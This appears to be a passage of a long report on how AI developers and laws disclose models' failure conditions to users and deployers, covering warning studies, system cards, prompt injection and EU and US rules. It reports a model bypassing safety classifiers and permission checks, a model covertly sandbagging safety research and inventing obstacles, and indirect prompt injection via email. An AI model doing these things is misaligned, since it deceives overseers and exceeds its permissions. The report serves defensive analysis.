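The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two specific warnings lowered trust slightly and made people a little less likely to want to use the chatbot again. But people who saw these warnings were about as convinced they were in the right as people who saw no label, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

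The evidence does not rule out that the warnings had some effect. The researchers had decided in advance that effects of at least 0.15 standard deviations would matter. The confidence intervals for both specific warnings include a reduction of about 0.2 in people's belief that they were right. For willingness to make amends, the interval for the longest warning rules out a meaningful increase, but the interval for the shorter one does not quite do so.

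The sycophancy warning was specific, accurate and always on screen, so it met several of the five conditions for a usable disclosure. It did not offer a better option, such as asking the chatbot to argue the other person's side. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them personally, and that feeling understood may affect people whatever they think of the source. The researchers recommend changing the model's behaviour, which would be the safer remedy if it works.

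*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), by contrast, found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent before a conversation made the chatbot less persuasive. The results may differ because people find it easier to resist someone who wants to change their mind than someone who agrees with them, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The same study also gives a reason to distrust surveys that ask whether people noticed a disclosure. About 79% of those who received the disclosure remembered it, but 29.5% of the control group said they remembered an AI label they had never seen.

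### Warnings while an agent is working

An AI agent carries out tasks such as sorting email or booking travel, so its user may see only the end result. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of warning by having 303 people complete realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. Fewer than one in ten people noticed a problem after a single warning at the start, about one in five did with a reminder beside every reply, and one in four did when an alert interrupted them because the output looked suspicious. Only 24% had noticed the opening warning.

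Interrupting people worked better than a passive mark, as it did in web browsers. The exact rates are less dependable than this order, because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes, and no group went without a warning. Interruptions helped most when the result was easy to check, as with a cover letter or a search result, and much less for travel plans or email.

Even with an interruption, three quarters of people missed the problem. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well made, and one participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A deployer that adds warnings without measuring their effect could therefore increase over-reliance.

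These studies are hard to combine because they measure different outcomes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on wrong AI advice, separates scepticism, checking and reliance. The review includes experiments with general warnings that measured reliance but not whether people checked the answer. Those experiments can't distinguish users who doubted an answer and checked it from users who simply rejected it, though checking is the better response.

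### Newer ways to find failure classes

Lessons and warnings are only as good as the developer's list of failures, which is slow to compile by hand. Newer automated methods search for failures more actively than IntegrAI, which works through a fixed set of examples.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new test questions, with web search and a code tool to establish the correct answers. The program alternates between unexplored topics and small variations on questions the tested model has failed. It favours questions whose variations have often caused failures, but gives a bonus to those it has tried less, so it does not keep testing the same weakness. It then groups the failures by both topic and kind of mistake.

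The program writes each description by comparing typical failures with cases at the edge of the group and with similar questions that the model answered correctly. The correct answers show where a failure class stops. Participants in the exam study lacked this information when they applied a description of sociology to moral scenarios. Huang and colleagues tested the method on 12 models but did not show the descriptions to users, so we don't know whether they would help people draw the boundaries better.

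*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups 2,664 test tasks by which of 18 models fail them. Fifty tasks chosen using these groups scored 0.81 on Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. Saban works at Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools, and so has an interest in the result. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to ask questions about images that a second model will answer incorrectly. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and covered 11 types of skill that no other method had explored. A model judged the answers, so some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes.

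A developer cannot put failure rates from such searches straight into a disclosure. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, one small open model failed 86% of the questions generated from a general knowledge exam, but the program was designed to find questions the model would fail. To calculate coverage and the error ratio, a developer needs a representative sample of real use. The search can suggest the failure class, and the developer can then use the sample to estimate how often users will encounter it and how often the AI is wrong when they do.

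### What a decisive trial would compare

None of these studies tested whether specific descriptions of a current model's real failures improve people's decisions in their own work. Such a trial would need at least four groups, all using the same AI on new cases:

| What the group receives | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| A general disclaimer | How people do with what most products offer now |
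| The disclaimer, and practice with feedback | How much comes from practice alone |
| The same practice, and descriptions to read beforehand | Whether people can remember the descriptions and match them to cases |
| The same practice and descriptions, shown on matching cases | How much people lose when they have to do the matching themselves |

The researchers should report accuracy separately for cases inside and outside the failure classes, because good and bad overrides could cancel out in an average. They should also record whether people checked doubtful answers and how long the checking took. Half of each group could have access to a better option, such as a colleague or a reference work, to test whether knowing about a failure helps people who don't have one. Repeating the test after a model update, with some people still using the old descriptions, would show how much harm outdated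 descriptions can do.

The trial would also have to be larger than earlier studies. In the road-image study, individual scores had a standard deviation of nine to ten points. To detect the 2.2-point gap between full lessons and plain practice, researchers would need about 300 people in each group, or 1,200 in all, and more for the comparisons within each half. Stringham and colleagues spent $390 on 20 participants. At that rate, 1,200 people would cost about $23,400. Doctors or programmers would charge far more, but an AI developer could still easily afford the trial.

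## What frontier model system cards tell the people who deploy them

Participants in the experiments described above each got a sentence or two about where an AI fails, but a firm that builds a product on Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT gets a system card that can run to hundreds of pages. Some of the failure classes in these cards are specific enough to change how a firm sets up its product. But developers write much of each card for people judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, so deployers have to search for the sentences relevant to them. Anthropic's most usable warnings are in a guide for programmers rather than a system card.

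### From model cards to release reports

Model cards began as a way of disclosing failure classes. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a page or two with each model, giving its intended use and its results for different groups of people and under different conditions. One of their sample cards was for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were much more likely to be wrong for older men than for anyone else. Users can act on this because they can usually tell when a photograph shows an older man.

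System cards grew out of the same idea but cover far more. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 card had about 60 pages. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 had 319, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, has no chapter on limitations. According to its contents list, chapters on catastrophic risks, hacking ability and alignment (whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends) take up 94 pages. Another 40 pages cover the model's capabilities, and 27 cover its welfare. Prompt injection, in which text that an AI reads carries hostile instructions, gets nine pages, and performance in different languages gets about two.

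The emphasis on severe risks is reasonable for models this capable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model was the company's first to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Governments and security teams need to know this, but it is of little use to a shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries.

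### Limitations a deployer can find

Anthropic's summary for Fable 5.1 includes several limitations that a firm could act on. When answering factual questions from memory, the model abstains less often than the earlier Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and also more wrong ones. A pharmacy that would rather have no answer than a wrong one could make the model look facts up. The model is also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A shop should therefore have its own software check whether a customer is entitled to a refund.

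In other places the summary omits the consequence for the firm, which has to work it out for itself. For example, the summary reports Anthropic's finding that the safety instructions it gives the model on claude.ai, its own chat site, improved how the model handled harmful requests. A firm that uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface writes its own instructions, so its product may behave worse than claude.ai unless it adds similar ones.

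While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate just below that, a company running a million completions a day would still have nearly 100 cases daily. Deployers can limit the harm by running agents where a failed permission check cannot do much damage.

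Readers also need to know which configuration Anthropic tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic tested whichever seemed appropriate, and each section states which one it used. A firm buying Fable could easily assume that a Mythos result reflects Fable's safeguards.

Some useful findings are in chapters that a deployer has little reason to open. Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an example from the section on biological threats in Anthropic's November system card. Teams of specialists had used Mythos 5.2 on demanding research tasks so that Anthropic could judge how much the model might help someone build a weapon. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A biotechnology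 firm that uses the model to choose research projects would want to know this so that it could ask an expert to judge whether a proposed project is new.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* is organised much more helpfully, with problems listed by what a programmer would notice, such as an agent that stops before the work is done, asks for approvals it doesn't need or starts too many helper agents. Each entry links to a remedy. For example, early stopping happens on long tasks and is more common when the programmer has set "effort", which controls how much the model thinks, to low or medium. Anthropic supplies text asking the model to finish the work, which the programmer can add to its instructions.

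In the guide, Anthropic also tells programmers to retest the effort setting rather than carry over the one that suited Fable 5.1, because the same level can mean a different amount of thinking in the new model. A separate section covers instructions written for earlier models. The guide's main gap is its lack of numbers. Anthropic writes that the model "sometimes" stops early, so a firm has to run its own tests to learn whether that means one task in five or one in five hundred.

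Developers also include general cautions in these cards. On 9 September OpenAI added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card explaining that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Google's 2025 model card for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro named hallucinations and weaknesses in causal understanding, complex logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning. These categories are very hard to match to a particular case. For example, an accountant asking about a tax rule cannot easily tell whether the answer requires complex logical deduction.

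Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* states, where buyers are likely to see it, that safeguards flag many requests about cybersecurity and biology and send them to less capable models. Teams doing legitimate work in these fields can apply for adjusted safeguards. The table shows which of the five conditions this and seven other stated limitations meet.

| Stated limitation | Where | Conditions met | What is missing |
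|---|---|---|---|
| Stops before long tasks are finished, more often at lower effort | Anthropic, guide to Fable 5.2, "Finish the whole task" | All five, though only partly specific | How often it happens |
| Sends some legitimate cybersecurity and biology requests to weaker models | Anthropic, product page for Fable 5.2, "Safeguards" | Delivery, better option, version | Which requests, and how many |
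| Overestimates the novelty of research ideas in biology | Fable 5.2 card, section 2.2, as quoted by Mowshowitz | Specific, matching, better option, version | Delivery to the firms that need it |
| Gives more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5 | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card, p. 4 | Matching, better option | Subjects affected; a result for the current version |
| Accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card, p. 3 | Matching, better option | How often; a result for the current version |
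| "Output quality varies by language" | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card, p. 11 | Matching | The weak languages, unless the reader turns to section 8.18 |
| Follows a small share of hostile instructions in outside text | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card, section 5.2 | Specific | A way to recognise the cases; a result for the current version |
| Is harder to monitor by reading its reasoning | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card, section 1 | Partly specific | An alternative for firms without their own monitoring research |

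A deployer can match most of these limitations to a situation, such as a particular language or a question the model must answer without a search tool. Comparisons with older models are harder to act on. "More readily than Opus 5" is informative to a firm that has measured the problem in Opus 5, but anyone new to Claude learns only the direction of the difference.

### Prompt injection

An AI agent that sorts email reads messages from strangers. If one contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the agent may follow it. Conventional software has long been able to separate commands from data. A database, for example, can treat whatever a customer types into a form as text, even if it looks like a command. A language model receives its instructions and the email as one stream of words, so it has to infer which words are instructions to follow.

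Developers distinguish direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's or deployer's rules, from indirect ones, in which the instructions arrive in a web page, file or message. A firm whose agent reads outside material should care most about indirect attacks, because the user may be innocent and never see the hostile text. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked directly through chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content. OpenAI had just added these results to the model's system card.

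For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over every query in the test. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. Resistance to direct attacks was 99.99%.

These figures are enough for a rough decision. Suppose a firm's agent reads 10,000 emails a day and ten of them contain attacks like those in the test. One attack would succeed every two or three days at the old rate, and about every seven weeks at the new rate. The firm might accept the new rate if the agent can only put messages into folders. If the agent can pay invoices, that rate is still far too high, and a person should approve each payment.

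The calculation uses a per-query average, which doesn't account for an attacker who keeps trying. For its multi-turn jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get harmful help from the model, OpenAI uses a stricter measure: the model passes only if it resists all of a given number of attempts. The next table applies that measure to the prompt injection figures, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

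| Attempts | Chance of resisting all of them at 96.23% | At 99.79% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 68% | 98% |
| 100 | 2% | 81% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 12% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the lower rows are probably too pessimistic. In Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would be practically certain to succeed. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder to achieve than others. Even so, an attacker with 200 attempts was more than four times as likely to succeed as one with a single attempt.

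The Opus 4.6 results are also a good example of reporting by setting, because a single average would have hidden how much the risk differed between desktop use and coding. On a desktop, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without the safeguards. A firm could conclude that letting the model edit code was much safer than letting it operate a desktop, and that the safeguards helped but were not enough on their own.

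In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic still divides its prompt injection tests into coding, computer use and browser use (sections 5.2.2.1 to 5.2.2.3). It also calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect attacks. A firm should first look up the section for its own kind of product, because even the best model so far on a benchmark may still fail too often to handle payments.

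Whether a test includes safeguards matters as much as its setting. OpenAI states that it ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections that users get. In the passage on its internal prompt injection tests, it does not specify whether those protections were included. If they were left out, a firm using the full product may be safer than the 99.79% result suggests. A firm that connects the model to its own tools may be less safe than that result suggests if the tests included them.

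The test results are also uncertain because of where the attacks come from. OpenAI both trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and evaluates them with it, so a model may become very good at resisting the attacks it trained on and remain weaker against others. For jailbreaks, OpenAI addressed this by having an attacker it had not used in training write half of the prompts. The security company Gray Swan also helped it test for prompt injection. Results from outside attackers deserve more weight in a purchasing decision, particularly because OpenAI has dropped two internal tests featured in earlier cards that became too easy for recent models.

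A deployer that cannot lower the failure rate can still limit what a successful attack achieves. It can keep agents that read outside text away from confidential files, block them from sending data to unknown addresses, or require approval for payments. This is harder when the agent's whole job is to read untrusted text. The AI Now Institute warns that firms using agents to check third-party code for vulnerabilities expose themselves to attacks hidden in that code. Such a firm could run the agent on an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data, and treat an "all clear" as provisional.

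Prompt injection therefore differs from the woodpecker example. Without a detector, the deployer can't tell which emails carry an attack, so warnings on individual cases are impossible. But the deployer does know which products read outside text and what they are allowed to do. It makes the decision once, when it sets up the agent, and for that it needs the attack success rate by setting, safeguard and number of attempts.

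### Worse work without notice

A failure class is especially hard to handle if the model does worse work and gives no sign of it. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed a drop in quality of this kind that it had built in on purpose, and OpenAI disclosed one that it had discovered and not intended.

In the original card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described measures that deliberately made the model less effective at helping people develop rival frontier models, for example with systems for training them. Willison relayed Jonathon Ready's observation that users would not know when this was happening. An engineer whose request triggered the safeguard might have spent days looking for the fault in their own code.

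Anthropic later changed the safeguard to send such requests to an Opus model instead, and recorded in the card's changelog that the safeguard no longer differs in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards. The disclosure did some good, although few deployers would have found it on their own in a 319-page document. A few attentive readers found and publicised the passage, and the timing makes it likely, though not certain, that the criticism led to the change.

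OpenAI described the unintended case on 4 November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when asked to help with some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as improving AI capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

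The drop coincided with ethical doubts from the model. Some of the tasks were plainly objectionable, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The problem is that the model appeared to cooperate, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, but it did not establish exactly why.

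A model that completes 10% of items instead of 16% finishes over a third less work. But its failure rate rises only from 84% to 90%, so a researcher who sees one failed item can't tell whether the problem was too hard or the model was holding back. To detect the same gap reliably in its own work, a laboratory would need about 500 graded items under each description, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Few outside groups could run such a test routinely.

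Different readers can do different things with the report:

| Reader | What they could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Change the training, improve its monitors and repeat the test on each new model |
| Safety researchers using GPT-6 Astra | Use another model for a sample of the work, have people check claimed obstacles, and treat a negative result as provisional |
| Outside evaluators | Include matched tasks in their tests of new models |
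| Firms doing ordinary programming | Very little, because the report gives no evidence of a drop in their work |

The second group has the most at stake, because a team that asked GPT-6 Astra to test a promising safety method in September or October may have dropped the method after the model produced a poor version of it. The report gives that team a reason to repeat the experiment. The team could use GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but it is less capable, and a smaller gap between framings does not guarantee better work overall. Describing the task in neutral terms might also help, but it withholds information that a model could properly use to object to harmful work. Inviting the model to state its objections and accepting an open refusal would be better.

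Ordinary firms are right to ask whether the same thing could happen with other work that conflicts with the model's values, such as debt collection or military logistics. OpenAI's comparison covers safety and capabilities research, so it doesn't show whether this happens elsewhere. A firm in such a field could run its own small comparison, but that would miss a moderate gap for the reasons just given.

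In the September card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could strategically underperform without detection in adversarial tests, and noted that these findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the overall alignment tests. The November report showed that Astra sometimes hid poor work in real use without any such instruction. A reader of the September card alone could reasonably have concluded that the model was able to do this but unlikely to.

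GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for two months when OpenAI published the report. That is quite fast for an investigation of a subtle problem, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that reflects badly on its own product. But the report gave users of GPT-6 Astra only 13 days' warning before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it as the flagship. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra need a fresh result, because this behaviour can change a lot from one model to the next, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

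### Audits and readers

Researchers have audited these documents more often than they have studied the people who read them. In 2024, Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but limitations and evaluation were among the sections they most often left empty. The study covers thousands of small projects, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, whose cards have the opposite problem of being too long.

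The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, models and effects. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies. The index is also an indirect measure of how useful the disclosures are to deployers, because a company can earn points for facts about training data or computing power that would not help anyone decide when to distrust an answer.

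The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, is closer to what deployers need. It examined 30 agents, which are often products that one company builds on another company's model. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. A system card for the underlying model does not fill this gap. If a travel company gives a model access to a payment system, for example, the agent's resistance to prompt injection depends partly on what the travel company built.

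*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how the models perform. Audits of this kind can help a deployer judge how far to trust a card, but none of them tests whether deployers made better choices after reading one.

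There is little evidence on who reads the cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with more downloads. Some people choosing a model therefore seem to notice whether it has a card, but the study does not show that they read about the model's limitations or acted on them.

Many deployers probably rely on intermediaries to read system cards for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, explains that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong", and tries to skip the ones that look as expected. Willison's post on Fable 5 picked out one paragraph. Such readers are valuable, but they select what is new or alarming, so they may leave out a long-standing weakness in Portuguese or in reading tables that could matter far more to a particular firm.

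### The developers' case

Developers have good reason not to write system cards like medical labels, because no company could measure error rates for everything its customers might try. The makers of the eye-disease test described earlier could test it on one camera and one disease. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists uses including software migrations, electronic device design and black hole physics.

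This argument rules out a complete list, but a partial one could still be useful. Many failures depend more on how a firm uses the model than on its industry. Early stopping on long tasks affects law firms and games studios alike, and prompt injection affects any product that reads outside text. Anthropic's guide for programmers already describes failures by how the model is used. Anthropic could take the modest step of adding measured failure rates to the guide, with a warning that they come from its own tasks.

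The pace of change is a stronger objection. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on 9, 22 and 29 September. It then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Deployers therefore had seven publications or revisions to read in 11 weeks, and asking for longer documents would make it harder to keep up.

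OpenAI's change log partly meets deployers' need for updates. For example, it records that on 22 September the company corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had configured the earlier test wrongly. Without the log, a firm that was building a medical chatbot and had saved the card at launch would have kept the wrong numbers. But the log covers only changes to the card, and deployers also need to know about changes to the model. Developers could carry a short list of known failure classes from one card to the next and mark each as fixed, still present or not yet retested. They already rerun many tests automatically, so the extra work would mostly be writing up the results. The list would also show when a developer had dropped a test, which readers can otherwise discover only by comparing old and new cards.

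Developers also worry that disclosure will help attackers. This is a serious concern for the exact wording of successful attacks or details of what a safeguard fails to recognise, but much less so for success rates. Someone who learns that attacks work more often in a web browser than in a coding tool still has to devise an attack, and could have found the weaker setting by experiment. Anthropic published success rates for Opus 4.6 by setting and number of attempts, so at least one developer has judged that the benefit outweighs the risk. If a particular weakness would be easy to exploit, the developer could tell affected customers privately, fix it, and publish the details afterwards.

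## Laws that require known failure conditions to be disclosed

Developers decide most of what goes into a system card, and a deployer that wants to know more can only ask. The EU and the US have both tried to change this by law. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to describe known failure conditions, and will require deployers to follow the instructions they receive. In January 2025 the US began requiring developers of health-record software to disclose the known risks of the software's predictive tools, but it has repealed that requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

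### What Article 13 requires

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 13 does not apply to Tesla's manual.

Developers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must include at minimum. The table compares the main required items with the five conditions for a usable disclosure.

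| Required content | Condition it supports | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and expected accuracy, and known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | Specific | Whether each circumstance needs its own error rate |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Specific, matching | How a user would recognise them |
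| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Specific | When it is appropriate |
| Specifications for input data, "when appropriate" | Matching | How much detail to give |
| Human oversight measures | Better option | Whether the overseer can do better than the system |
| Planned changes, maintenance and software updates | Version | Whether each update needs a new test |

The duty to describe risks covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For example, the developer of a CV-screening tool might foresee that employers will also use it to choose whom to promote. The duty also covers circumstances that are foreseeable but not yet known, so a developer cannot avoid it by not testing.

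The weakest point is that developers do not have to disclose an error rate. A developer could name "unusual CV formats" as a circumstance that affects accuracy and argue that it had complied, but an employer would still not know which formats cause errors or how often.

### What deployers must do with the instructions

Under Article 26, deployers must use a high-risk system in accordance with its instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must also:

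- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell the developer and the authorities, and suspend use, if they have reason to think that even correct use may create a risk.

A firm that ignores a warning in a system card does not break a rule of this kind. Article 26 therefore gives developers a reason to write instructions that deployers can follow, and deployers a reason to read them. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the duty does not extend to people using AI for purely personal purposes, so it would not apply to a birdwatcher using an identification app.

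The instructions go to the deployer, which has to get them to the staff who make each decision. Employers must also tell job applicants that they are using such a system. But Article 26 does not require them to disclose its failure classes to applicants, so an applicant whose CV falls into one may never find out.

### What model developers owe the firms that build on them

A company that builds a CV-screening product on a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, is the developer of the high-risk system, so it has to write the Article 13 instructions. To write them, it needs to know where the underlying model fails.

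Article 53 requires model developers to give such companies documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, maximum input size and training data. It does not list error rates or known failure conditions, so the main legal basis for asking about them is the word "limitations" in Article 53. The article also protects trade secrets.

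Suppose the company wants to know whether the model misreads Romanian CVs more often than English ones. Annex XII entitles it to know how long a CV the model can accept, but does not expressly entitle it to results by language. If the model is free and open-source, its developer may not have to provide this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. In either case, the company may have to test the model on Romanian CVs itself before it can write adequate instructions.

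### Later dates and late standards

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The artificialintelligenceact.eu pages *Article 13* and *Article 26* give the new dates for those articles.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | February 2025, in a stricter form until July 2026 |
| Document general-purpose models for firms that build on them (Article 53) | 2 August 2025; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
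| Tell people about certain uses of AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Supply and follow instructions, Annex III systems such as CV screening | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 |
| Supply and follow instructions, AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028, moved from 2 August 2027 |

The duties that already apply require little disclosure of failure classes. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, on which the Commission has published *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. A provider can comply without disclosing where its chatbot fails.

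Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into detailed requirements, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late preparation of these standards as one reason for changing the Act. Developers therefore still had no complete set of standards defining adequate instructions.

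AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* matches engineering practices, such as techniques that explain a system's output, to parts of Article 13. Such guides help developers gather the information but cannot determine how specific an instruction must be. The future standards could do that by requiring a test result for every circumstance a developer names. If they require only a heading called "limitations", a developer could still write "accuracy may vary" under it.

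### Rewriting "accuracy may vary"

Suppose a tool sorts job applications into suitable and unsuitable. Its developer tests it on 2,000 applications that experienced recruiters have already sorted, half into each group, and finds that it does badly on applicants with long career breaks.

| | Career break over 12 months | No such break |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 120 | 880 |
| Suitable applicants the tool rejected | 36 (30%) | 44 (5%) |
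| Unsuitable applicants the tool rejected | 135 | 765 |
| Share of rejections that were wrong | 21% | 5% |

Applicants with long breaks make up 12% of the suitable applicants but 45% of those wrongly rejected. If the developer cannot fix the problem, it could replace "accuracy may vary" with this instruction:

> In tests in March 2028, version 4.2 of the tool rejected 30% of suitable applicants with a career break of more than 12 months, compared with 5% of other suitable applicants. The tool marks applications that show such a break "career break". A recruiter with authority to overrule the tool must read each marked application before you reject it. About one in five of the marked applicants the tool rejects will be suitable. The recruiter must also read any application whose CV has no dates before you reject it, because the tool cannot detect a break in it. These figures apply only to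 version 4.2.

The figures make the instruction specific, and the mark lets a recruiter match it to an application. If the developer shows the text on the screen where recruiters confirm rejections, the person making the decision will also see it. It is better for the recruiter to read the application themselves. The employer can tell from the version number and date when the figures are out of date. Under Article 13, the text covers accuracy, a known circumstance that affects accuracy, and an oversight measure.

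The extra work is manageable. At three minutes each, reading the 171 rejected applications that show a long break would take about eight and a half hours and could recover 36 suitable people, or one every 14 minutes. Reading the other 809 rejections would recover one about every 55 minutes. These figures assume that recruiters spot every suitable applicant, so the real return would be lower.

Parents and people who have been ill are more likely to have long breaks, so the failure may discriminate against women or disabled people. The developer should also report results for these groups in the instruction. Health data is legally sensitive, but the Omnibus lets developers and deployers process such data to detect bias where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The instruction should also keep a general caution about failures the developer has not found.

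### The US rule for health-record software

The US rule covered health-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Certification is voluntary, but according to National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

ONC's 2024 HTI-1 rule required developers to give users information about predictive tools in this software, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 required pieces of information, called "source attributes", including who paid for the tool, its known risks and limits, the data it was trained on and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses. For example,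 a developer that had tested a sepsis alert only on adults could warn a hospital not to use it on children.

Developers had to write the descriptions in plain language but could put them behind a link. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that ONC set no performance baselines or thresholds, and that the rule did not cover tools that hospitals built themselves outside the certified product.

Like Article 13 of the AI Act, HTI-1 required developers to disclose known risks, but unlike the Act, it did not require hospitals to act on those disclosures. HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC has repealed both the disclosure and the risk management requirements.

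### Why ONC removed the duty

ONC proposed the repeal, known as HTI-5, in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the displays became available. It gave several reasons:

- Developers reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information.
- ONC had found no public evidence that the displays had improved care. It had once estimated that the rule could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis tools.
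- The duty fell on certified developers but not on other companies selling similar AI.
- Developers considered the requirements a burden on innovation, and a 2025 presidential order called for removing barriers to American AI.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC scaled back its plans overall but kept the repeal of the AI duties. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the rule removes the source attribute and risk management requirements. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven, so it does not show how much the AI disclosures cost.

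### Whether anyone opened the displays

ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. This does not show that nobody had done so, and ONC cited no usage logs. For its point about clinicians, it cited a letter from developers, who wanted the duty removed.

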